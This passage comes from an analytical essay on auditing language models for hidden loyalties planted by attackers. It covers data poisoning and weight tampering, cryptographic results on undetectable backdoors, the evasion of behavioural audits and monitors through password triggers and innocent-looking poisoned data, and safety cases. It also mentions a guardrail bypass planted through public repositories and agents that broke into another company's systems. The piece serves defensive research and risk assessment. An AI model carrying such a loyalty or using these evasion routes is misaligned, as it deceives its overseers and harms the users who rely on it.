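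| Post-training data | Usually an insider or a stolen account | Poisoned examples in a much smaller collection | Who added or changed the data, and which training run used it | A difference between the model before and after the run, mixed with the run's intended effects | Easier to restrict to chosen conditions |
| Direct weight changes | Permission to alter stored weights | None | Access to storage and changes to saved files | A difference from the last saved copy | Sometimes damage to other abilities, otherwise only the loyalty itself |

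Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the main threat. Poisoning pretraining data is the easiest route because it requires no access to the company. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that text later let users bypass the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. But an outsider can't control whether poisoned documents get past the developer's filters and into the training set, or what the model learns from them. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether poisoning pretraining data can produce a sophisticated loyalty.

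Post-training data gives an attacker more control. An insider can see how the company filters it, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet it less carefully than text from the internet. But the dataset is smaller and has fewer contributors, so investigators are more likely to trace a suspicious example to whoever added it. Still, Banerjee and Aarne warn that some poisoned data passes inspection even when the inspector knows how the attack works.

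Banerjee and Aarne rate direct weight changes as a lower priority because crude changes damage the model, and developers can see the damage by comparing the model's error with that of saved copies. A Microsoft researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* says that finding more careful changes reliably requires comparison with the original weights. An attacker could also replace the whole model with one trained elsewhere. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, which are short codes computed from the weights that change if anyone alters the weights.

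Evidence from these routes can raise the minimum detection rate even when the behavioural audit is weak. Suppose behavioural tests catch a certain loyalty only 5% of the time, and inspectors find traces of its installation 10% of the time if the attacker used pretraining data, 50% if the attacker used post-training data, and 90% if the attacker changed the weights directly. If the two kinds of evidence fail independently, the combined detection rates are 14.5%, 52.5% and 90.5%. The attacker would choose pretraining data, so the minimum would be 14.5%. But if that route can't produce the loyalty, the minimum is 52.5%, about ten times the rate from behavioural tests alone.

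Logs help only if someone independent reads them. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. If the attacker decides who investigates, the 50% and 90% in this example could fall close to zero.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors escape every efficient detector. The proofs cover particular kinds of model and access, so they apply to hidden loyalties only where those conditions hold.

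*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could return an accurate model with a hidden mechanism that approves any application after a tiny change to it, but only someone with a secret key can work out what to change. The paper calls the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

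If no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, an efficient audit will report a backdoor almost equally often in both, so a negative result is almost no evidence about whether a model has one.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this separately for two levels of access:

- **Black-box access.** The auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. The theorem covers models from any training procedure for classifiers, and it assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. An auditor who also had the weights might notice the mechanism, but still could not find an input that sets it off.
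- **White-box access.** The auditor has the weights and the training data. This theorem covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer and randomly chosen features. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, namely problems about lattices for one kind of network and the search for a hidden cluster in a random graph for the other. The attacker must also control the random numbers used in training.

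Developers choose random starting values for a large language model's many layers, then train all of them extensively. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They also suggest that backdoors from data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods detect traces of poisoning.

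Christiano and colleagues give the defender the easier task of judging a single input rather than the whole model. The attacker starts with a clean function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger and on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender then sees either the clean function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which; a random guess is right half the time.

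With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed nearly every time if ε is small enough compared with 1/d. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For language models, d is so large that this guarantee has little practical value. With realistic computing power, the defender can still succeed for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

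But no efficient defender can do much better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small Boolean circuits (networks of simple logical operations), even when the defender can see the whole circuit and is given the trigger. This theorem assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

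### Why the theorems leave room for detection

These results imply that, if the cryptographic assumptions are right, no efficient audit can guarantee a useful detection rate against every backdoor that someone could write into a model. A developer who claims that an audit would catch any hidden loyalty is therefore claiming too much, however many tests the audit includes.

These results don't show that actual loyalties are undetectable. The backdoors in the black-box theorem almost never act without a special input, because otherwise an auditor could find them by sampling. A loyalty that acts in 1% of ordinary conversations would probably appear within a few hundred of them, and no cryptography can hide it from an auditor who would recognise it. The theorem is most relevant to loyalties triggered by a password, which are already the hardest for behavioural audits to catch.

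The auditor may also know more than the theorems assume. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the secret information used to build their altered circuit could easily spot the trigger. They suggest that access to the training process might similarly help against a model that became deceptive during training, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. In the white-box setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attack depends on tampering with random numbers, so a client could prevent it by supplying those numbers and verifying the computation.

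Attackers who can only poison data may not be able to use cryptography in this way. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors in which the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

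Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the models had to give a fixed response when the list satisfied a secret rule. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacked models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and defenders with the same number of examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both the attacked models and the defenders did no better than chance, at about 50%. The attacked models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

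That is encouraging for investigators who already have examples of a model acting on a loyalty, but it helps much less in an ordinary audit, where nobody has seen such behavior or knows whether a loyalty exists. Kaneko states that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. In one experiment, defenders obtained usable examples with an existing search tool, at least when the trigger required no more than eight secret strings to appear together. But the search used the exact response that the attacker had trained into the model. An auditor has no such response to search for if the loyalty isn't tied to a fixed action.

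### What limits attackers

A practical bound can leave out options that attackers can't use, and several things might shorten the list.

The most obvious limit on an attacker's choice of method is access. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, with the money and skill for long operations, but even states have limited supplies of unknown software flaws to exploit and risk retaliation if others trace an attack to them. Employees already have access but risk prison. Terrorist groups would mostly have to rely on crude poisoning of public data. A state that has recruited the right employee could still install a loyalty through the stored weights, so whether an attacker has that option depends largely on the developer's security.

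An attacker also needs enough skill to give the model one specific aim and enough evidence to trust the result. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* compares this to the problem developers face in aligning a model, since making a model reliably serve a dictator may be about as hard as making it reliably serve its users. A narrow loyalty is easier to check, because the attacker knows the activation condition and can try it. For a broad loyalty, the attacker has to predict how the model will behave in untested situations. According to the essay, this difficulty probably would not stop everyone, since some attackers might accept a 90% chance of disaster for a 10% chance of controlling a superintelligence.

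Broad loyalties may also need more training data. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to install a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Kwon argues that a loyalty that carries over to new situations would probably take many more documents. Lamerton and Roger have some evidence for this. Their fixed-sentence backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, while their narrow loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to act in around 70% of the intended cases.

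The number of poisoned examples affects how likely data inspection is to find one. If inspectors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading and recognising any given poisoned example, they would have a 22% chance of finding at least one of 250, but would almost certainly find at least one of 60,000. However, Lamerton and Roger's total includes their counterexamples, and better data might produce the same loyalty with fewer examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did. If the examples look innocent, the chance of recognising each one could be close to zero, and a larger number of them would then help inspectors very little.

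A hidden loyalty is useful to an attacker only if the model acts on it, and each act gives someone a chance to notice. If monitoring after release has a 1% chance of exposing each act, 100 acts carry a 63% chance of exposure. That is an obstacle for an attacker who wants to sway public opinion or weaken thousands of programs, but not for one who needs the model to act only once, at a decisive moment.

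An attacker with long-term plans may need the loyalty to persist into successor models, while one who only wants vulnerabilities in this year's software doesn't. Kwon argues that the need to persist forces a loyal model to interfere with a few predictable things, such as its successor's training data or weights, or its developers' decisions, and that defenders can concentrate their monitoring there. If each new generation had an independent 20% chance of exposing the loyalty, the chance of exposure within five generations would be 67%. But the chances wouldn't be independent if the same audit kept missing the loyalty for the same reason. Kwon also warns that the models doing the monitoring might be compromised too.

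### A bound for a specified attacker

Nobody can bound the detection rate for every possible attacker, so a useful claim has to specify which attackers it covers. For example, an auditor might claim that an audit catches at least 80% of working loyalties installed by someone who can add up to 1,000 post-training examples, can't alter stored weights, and has read the published description of the audit. Each condition narrows the attacker's options and needs its own evidence, such as tests of the company's access controls.

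A developer could estimate the minimum detection rate against an attacker who chooses how to install the loyalty by asking independent red teams to install loyalties that the audit misses. The developer would fix the tests, the investigator model, the thresholds and the instructions to human readers before the teams start, so that nobody can change the audit after seeing what it missed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a government-led version, in which private security companies try to poison frontier models.

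The teams that install the loyalties should have the same access and knowledge as the attackers the claim is about. If real attackers could rehearse against the audit, the teams must be able to as well. Models that researchers have trained not to confess a planted loyalty, like those in AuditBench, are a weaker test because no one is trying to find out what this particular audit misses. Each team should also have to show that its model acts on the loyalty at an agreed rate in conversations chosen by a referee. Otherwise a team could win by submitting a model without a working loyalty. As in other blind tests, some of the models should have no loyalty installed.

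Auditors need to report results separately for each kind of loyalty and installation route. Suppose teams plant 29 loyalties of each of three kinds and the audit catches all 87. Pooling the results gives a 95% lower confidence bound on sensitivity of about 97%, but that bound applies to an attacker who picks among the kinds at random. If the attacker picks the kind the audit is least likely to catch, the auditor needs a bound that holds for all three kinds at once. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among the kinds gives a bound of about 87% for each.

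Even this figure depends on the red teams' ability. Getting a loyalty past the audit proves that the audit can miss it, but a team may fail only because it lacked time or ideas. If ten independent teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is still 26%. That bound does not apply to a dissimilar attacker, such as an intelligence service with several years to prepare. Developers would also have to repeat the exercise when new attack methods appear.

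A detection bound that covers only some attackers gives no reason to think attacks by others are less likely. Suppose the prior probability of a hidden loyalty is 2%, with 1.2 percentage points from attackers the bound covers and 0.8 from others, such as insiders who can alter the weights. If the audit catches 87% of loyalties installed by covered attackers, but flags those installed by others only 5% of the time, the same rate as for clean models, a negative result lowers the total to about 0.97%. Attackers outside the bound account for more than four fifths of that remaining probability, so improving the same audit further would reduce the risk much less than tightening control over who can change the weights.

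## How a negative result can enter a safety case

Before deploying a model, someone must judge whether the remaining risk of a hidden loyalty is acceptable, and a negative audit result is only part of the evidence they need. Companies in aviation and nuclear power use a safety case to make the full argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also requires the argument to be defensible, so readers should expect to challenge it.

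### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case divides a top claim into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test result, an access log or the record of a review. It also includes arguments for why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.

Google DeepMind has published a case of this kind about scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that a model's developer didn't intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues make the main claim that a model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. They argue that such harm would require both basic awareness of its situation and the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans, so a model that lacks either is safe. As evidence, they report that current models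 passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 2 of 5 tests of stealth. A critic can dispute the evidence, perhaps because the tests are unrealistic, or dispute the argument by describing severe harm that requires neither ability.

An argument from inability would be weak against many hidden loyalties. A model that inserts one vulnerability when it reads a password doesn't need to understand its situation or plan around its overseers, because the attacker has already done both. A safety case against hidden loyalties therefore has to rely mainly on other claims.

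### A worked case

Suppose a bank wants its programmers to use a coding agent for six months. Employees will review every change, and the agent will have no access to the live payment systems. The safety case's top claim is that the chance of a hidden loyalty causing serious harm in that time is below 0.1%. Serious harm means that a vulnerability the agent wrote for a principal's benefit reaches the payment systems. Four smaller claims support the top claim.

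| Claim | What the audit contributes | What other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the audit would probably have caught a loyalty of the kinds tested | Results on planted loyalties and clean models | Reasons to think real loyalties are about as easy to detect as planted ones |
| Coverage: the kinds tested include most of those that could cause serious harm here | A record of the principals, conditions and tasks tested | An analysis of who would gain from weakening the bank's software, and how |
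| Integrity: it is unlikely that anyone installed a loyalty | Little, unless the audit included the training data | Access logs, records of where the data came from, and proof that the bank runs the audited weights |
| Limits on harm: a loyalty that the audit missed would probably not do serious harm | Nothing | Code review, restricted permissions and monitoring |

Banerjee and Aarne divide the defences against hidden loyalties into four approaches, one of which is auditing the model. Two others, securing the developer's infrastructure and auditing its data, support the claim about integrity. The fourth, AI control, supports the claim about limits on harm. It is designed to detect and block harmful acts while the model is in use, since nobody may ever be certain of the model's integrity.

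The four claims can be combined in one calculation. For each kind of loyalty k, let πₖ be the prior probability that the model has it, sₖ the audit's sensitivity to it, and hₖ the probability that it causes serious harm if the audit misses it. When loyalties are rare and follow-up removes false alarms, the chance of serious harm after a negative result is approximately

Σ πₖ(1 − sₖ)hₖ

Suppose that broad loyalties and password-triggered ones each have a prior probability of 1%, and that the audit catches 90% of the broad loyalties and 5% of the password-triggered ones. A missed loyalty has a 30% chance of causing serious harm. Suppose also that good training records would lower each prior to 0.3%, and that a second code review would lower the chance of serious harm from a missed loyalty to 10%.

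| Evidence taken into account | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60% |
| The audit | 0.32% |
| The audit and the training records | 0.095% |
| The audit, the training records and the second review | 0.03% |

The audit alone doesn't bring the risk below 0.1%. It can only about halve the risk, because it misses nearly all password-triggered loyalties, which make up half of the total. Even an audit that caught every broad loyalty would leave a risk of 0.29%. The training records reduce the risk more because they lower the prior for both kinds of loyalty. A developer who couldn't defend the 0.3% figure would have to limit the harm another way, such as by keeping the agent away from payment code.

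### Wording the audit claim

The audit's own contribution to the bank's safety case has to be a statement that somebody could check. This one would not be defensible:

> Extensive red-teaming by leading experts found no evidence of hidden loyalties, so the model can be trusted.

A defensible version is longer and promises less:

> The auditors tested the weights with the attached checksum, using the bank's system prompt and tools. They could read the model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, but not its activations. For each of 25 named principals, they ran 3,000 conversations from different seed prompts, in which the agent worked on payment code that mentioned the principal or its products. They found no vulnerability that appeared to serve the principal. In a separate test, their judge recognised at least 80% of such vulnerabilities. They therefore exclude, with 90% confidence, a loyalty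 to any of the 25 that acts in more than 1 in 800 conversations of this kind. To test the audit itself, three outside teams planted 29 loyalties of this kind through post-training data. In a blind test, the audit caught all 29 and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models. The result does not cover loyalties activated by a password, loyalties to other principals, or a model that recognises the tests.

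The 1 in 800 figure comes from two steps. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean conversations exclude a rate of recognisable acts above 0.1%. Dividing 0.1% by the judge's recognition rate of 80% gives 0.125%, or 1 in 800. Each step has a 5% chance of error, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, provided the conversations are independent.

The bank can then apply this rate to its expected use of the agent. If the agent has 10,000 conversations of this kind each month and acts on a hidden loyalty in 1 in 800 of them, it would insert about 12 vulnerabilities a month. The audit hasn't ruled out a loyalty that the agent acts on less often than that, so the bank still needs code review to catch any vulnerabilities it inserts.

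*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence offered can't support the claim. The first statement above is fragile for both reasons. Nobody could repeat "extensive red-teaming", and failing to find a loyalty doesn't establish that the model can be trusted. The second avoids both problems only if the auditors share their prompts with someone who can rerun them.

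### Whether two audits are better than one

A developer may want to combine several audits. Suppose two audits each miss 20% of loyalties. If their misses are independent, 4% of loyalties escape both, but if they miss the same models, 20% do. If the prior probability of a loyalty is 2% and neither audit gives false alarms, two negative results reduce it to 0.08% in the first case and 0.41% in the second, which is the same probability that one negative result would leave.

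Most pairs of audits will fall somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of loyalties that escape both is

0.04 + 0.16ρ

A correlation of 0.5 therefore raises the joint miss rate from 4% to 12%.

Audits that use the same investigator model or the same list of principals tend to miss the same loyalties. Misses can also be correlated between audits that have nothing in common, because some loyalties are harder to find by any method. Suppose half of all loyalties are easy to find and half are hard, and each audit misses 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. If the audits' misses were independent overall, 4% of loyalties would be missed by both. But if they are independent only within each half, about 7% are missed by both, and nearly all of these are hard ones.

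Audits are more plausibly independent when they could fail only for different reasons. A behavioural audit misses a loyalty triggered by a password if nobody types the password, and an inspection of the training data misses it if the poisoned examples look innocent. An attacker could evade both audits, but would have to choose a password that testers won't try and also disguise the poisoned examples.

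A developer can measure the dependence between two audits by running both on the same planted loyalties and counting how many escape both. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 4% takes at least 74 planted models, and 74 are enough only if none escapes both audits. If the true rate were 4%, the developer would expect about three of the 74 to escape both, so a convincing test would need either far more models or much better audits. Without such a measurement, the safety case should give the pair no more credit than the better audit alone. It should still count the false alarms of both, because two audits that each flag 5% of clean models could together flag up to 10%.

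### Clean tests and long deployments

A test also has to support a claim about future use, which usually lasts much longer than the test. Ordinary Bayesian inference could support such a claim, but it needs a prior for how often a loyalty would act if it existed, and nobody has good grounds for choosing one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the beliefs that the assessor can defend, and it assumes the worst about everything else. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) use it to find the lowest probability, across a collection of possible priors, that software will run without failure in the future.

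Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that there is a 98% chance that the model has no loyalty. If there is one, it could act at any rate p. The chance that it doesn't act in n test conversations and then acts at least once in the next N is

(1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

A model that often acts on a hidden loyalty would probably have done so during the test, and a model that hardly ever does probably won't during deployment either. The worst rate is therefore somewhere in between. The table shows that rate for several lengths of deployment after 10,000 clean test conversations, and the resulting chance of at least one loyal act. The figures assume that conversations are independent and that the judge recognises every loyal act.

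| Conversations after the test | Worst activation rate | Highest chance of at least one loyal act |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 42,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 1 in 217,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 million | 1 in 11 million | 2.0% |

A clean test cuts the initial 2% to 0.5% if the deployment is as long as the test, but makes almost no difference if the deployment is 100 times as long. For a popular model, the worst-case figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assessor's confidence before testing. If training records raised that confidence from 98% to 99.4%, the figure for a million conversations would fall from 1.9% to about 0.6%, which no feasible amount of extra testing would achieve in this example.

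One response is to deploy in stages. After a clean test of 10,000 conversations, a developer could allow 10,000 monitored conversations, then 20,000, then 40,000, so that no stage has more conversations than the test and earlier stages combined. If the monitoring can recognise when the model acts on a hidden loyalty, the developer would probably catch the first instance while relatively few people were using the model. Staging doesn't make the model less likely to act on a loyalty eventually.

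The assumption of independent conversations matters too. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) warn that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how correlation can limit what an assessor learns from a clean run. Let θ be the initial confidence that the system has no fault at all, and φ the confidence that its test runs are positively correlated. In one scenario, confidence that the failure rate is below b rises from θ only to

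θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ]

With θ at 98%, φ at 1% and b at 0.1%, this is about 99%. The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula because runs that always succeed or fail together amount to a single test. An assessor therefore needs other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for a clean run. One is that the test oracle, which decides whether a test has failed, is faulty. In an audit for loyalties, the oracle is the judge that reads the transcripts.

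### What developers have published

Anthropic released one of the first documents of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might of their own accord take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They didn't consider those two points sufficient, so they also analysed the most likely routes to harm one by one.

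Bowman and colleagues called their document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were estimating the existing level of risk, not arguing that it was below a preset level. That makes it easier to be candid, but leaves someone else to decide whether the risk is acceptable. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report. Both accepted its assessment of the risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. They had also seen evidence that the report doesn't include, so an outside reader must rely partly on their judgement.

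The report concerns misalignment in general, as do Anthropic's later statements about Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. Its conclusion about dangerous goals isn't a negative result on hidden loyalties, because a model that writes one vulnerability when given a password might have no consistent or coherent goal.

OpenAI took up safety cases after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as aviation safety cases, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

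Some of the proposed safeguards would also be useful in a case about loyalties. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include reviewing training datasets by hand and with AI agents, tracking how often models recognise tests, and storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. The dataset reviews could support the claim about integrity. The stored transcripts would help investigators reconstruct what an agent did, but wouldn't show which employee added a suspicious training example. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and an attacker could act earlier in training or replace the weights later.

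By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gains wider access. That order is unhelpful against a loyalty designed to stay inactive until release, because the earlier evidence of alignment would look good whether or not the loyalty was there.

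Developers also need a safety case for using a model internally, because a model with a loyalty meant to spread to later models would act on it there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk assessment to models it deploys externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

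Developers have reasons to judge their own safety cases too generously. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepMind's argument as it applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with limited contact with DeepMind. They tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter DeepMind's bias toward confirming that it was.

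Barrett and colleagues looked for defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine part of an argument if justified. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues replied with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Each accident required only one change that ordinary controls let through, and no stealth. The same objection applies to the bank's case if it treats code review as a reliable barrier, because a loyal agent may need to get only one bug past the reviewers.

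Barrett and colleagues also graded how strongly the test results supported different claims. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the stealth of top humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The grades for situational awareness were the same. They didn't use numerical likelihood ratios because choosing the numbers would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as independent. An audit for loyalties can do somewhat better because planted loyalties provide measured detection rates, but applying those rates to real loyalties still requires subjective judgement.

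Several of their complaints were about missing information. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm or said whether the system covered by the case included tools and long-term memory. It also hadn't said whether "internal deployment" meant one team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to make a decision. The bank's case would have the same weaknesses if it didn't define serious harm and describe what the agent can reach.

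They concluded that behavioural evaluations of a black-box model can't provide enough assurance on their own for a deployment where failure could do severe harm. They argued that tests of the product need support from evidence about the organisation and the process that produced it, as in aviation and nuclear power. This argument is particularly strong for hidden loyalties, because an insider could have tampered with the process.

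### Whether behavioural evidence can support a claim of absence

Seth and Sankarapu raise a more fundamental objection in their position paper. A model that hides a property during testing produces the same behavioural record as a model that never had it, so no amount of good test performance can put an upper limit on the chance that the property is present. They accept that behavioural tests are adequate for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability, but consider them insufficient for claims that a model has no hidden objective.

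They argue that regulation now depends on claims of the second kind. None of the seven laws and policy documents they examined most closely, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, relies only on claims that independent auditors could verify with their current access.

A clean behavioural test is no evidence against a loyalty that never shows in testing. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for a loyalty triggered by a password the testers never type and for the backdoors in the impossibility theorems. But many loyalties would show at least occasionally, and a clean test is evidence against those. The share of possible loyalties that hide perfectly, which behavioural testing can't measure, sets a minimum on the probability that testing can reach, as gaps in coverage do. With a prior of 2%, that minimum is about 0.2% if a tenth of possible loyalties hide perfectly and 1.8% if nine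 tenths do.

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. In their proposed pilot, the developer would supply a probe that reads a property from the model's activations, an experiment showing which components the behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after training. An independent body would set minimum standards in advance. A verifier would then repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome even if it failed. They concede that these methods aren't mature enough to close the gap alone.

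The pilot would help less with hidden loyalties than its motivation suggests. It is designed for claims that a model reliably does something, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, and the verifier can test such a claim on new prompts. To show that a loyalty is absent, the developer would need a probe for a loyalty that nobody has seen. Probes trained on planted loyalties might work, but they could be detecting traces of the planting, and they would probably miss a loyalty if nobody typed the password that triggers it.

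The proposed standard for probes, an AUROC of at least 0.95, is also lower than it looks. If the probe's scores for loyal and ordinary responses are normally distributed with the same spread, a probe that just meets this standard catches about half of the loyal responses at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* instead proposes about half a dozen largely independent checks, including behavioural tests, interpretability audits and monitoring after release, because no single check is reliable. If a check finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. The essay acknowledges that this approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. It hypothesises that a model that eventually passes every check is very likely to be aligned.

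If six checks each miss half of all hidden loyalties and their misses are independent, about 1.6% of loyalties would escape all six. But if a fifth of loyalties escaped every check, adding more checks of the same sort would never reduce the overall miss rate below 20%. The case for combining checks therefore depends on whether each kind of loyalty could be caught by at least one of them.

Anthropic's essay argues that evading all the checks would be extremely difficult for a model of roughly human ability, because it would have to tell real opportunities from tests and act harmfully without its reasoning or internal features ever revealing the intention. This is a good argument about misalignment that arises by accident, but it is weaker against an attacker, who can do much of this work beforehand by choosing a loyalty that needs little reasoning and a password that no test contains.

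The essay also says that there have been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. This is weak evidence, because people are less likely to learn of cases that testing can't catch.

Repeated attempts can weaken the checks too. If a developer retrains a model until it passes, and each version is unrelated to the last, the final pass is as strong evidence as a first pass would be. But if retraining suppresses the signs of a loyalty without removing it, each round selects for a loyalty that is harder to detect. The essay suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all the checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, while one with two or three might go wrong after a handful of rounds. An earlier set of safety case sketches from Anthropic includes the useful precaution of never training a model against a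 measurement that the safety case will rely on. The sketch that relies on interpretability would validate its detectors on three model organisms. Even if the detectors succeeded on all three, that would establish a sensitivity of only 37% or more.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if, for example, over two or three years evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. The audit in which one researcher correctly identified three planted saboteurs is a small step in that direction, but those models did not try to hide from auditors.

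For the bank's safety case, the two views are compatible in practice. The case needs an honest estimate of the loyalties the audit would miss, and enough protection against them from other sources. It doesn't include the claim that the model has no loyalty, so it doesn't need the proof that Seth and Sankarapu say behavioural tests can't give. A developer who published only the audit and claimed that the model was loyal to nobody would be making the mistake Seth and Sankarapu describe.

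### When the claim expires

A negative result describes one model in one setting, so a safety case has to specify which changes would void it. Phuong and colleagues treat their safety case as valid for the tested model and its immediate successors, as long as the model passes fewer than 80% of the tests in at least one of the two sets. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind is trying to improve many of the abilities whose absence the case relies on. They want a safety case to state how long it is valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

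Extending the result to immediate successors makes even less sense for loyalties than for abilities. Abilities often grow gradually between versions, but a single training run can install a loyalty. Any further fine-tuning should therefore void the audit claim until someone repeats the audit on the new weights. The checksum in the bank's claim makes it easy to notice that the weights have changed.

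New tools or a new system prompt can change how a model behaves even if the weights stay the same. Grok 4 could look up Elon Musk's posts only when it had a search tool, and the models that favoured their own makers did so only when they knew who those makers were. Longer tasks can change behaviour too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running work failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited use.

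An increase in use can invalidate the top claim while the audit claim remains true. If the bank's agent went from 10,000 conversations about payment code a month to a million, the rate the audit couldn't rule out would allow 1,250 vulnerabilities a month instead of 12. The code reviewers would have much more to catch and less time to review each change.

The list of principals can also become outdated. If a software supplier buys the model's developer, the supplier becomes a much more plausible principal than when the auditors drew up their list. Suppose the auditors tested 25 principals, each with a prior of 0.1%, and negative results at 95% sensitivity left a combined probability of 0.125%. Adding one untested principal with a prior of 0.1% would nearly double that probability. An election could have a similar effect if the model is loyal to an office, since the person it serves would change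 though the model would not.

If the test prompts leak, the sensitivity figure should be void for any attacker who could have seen them before the model was finished. The integrity claim should be void if there are signs that someone tampered with the training data or the stored weights, even if the audit was sound.

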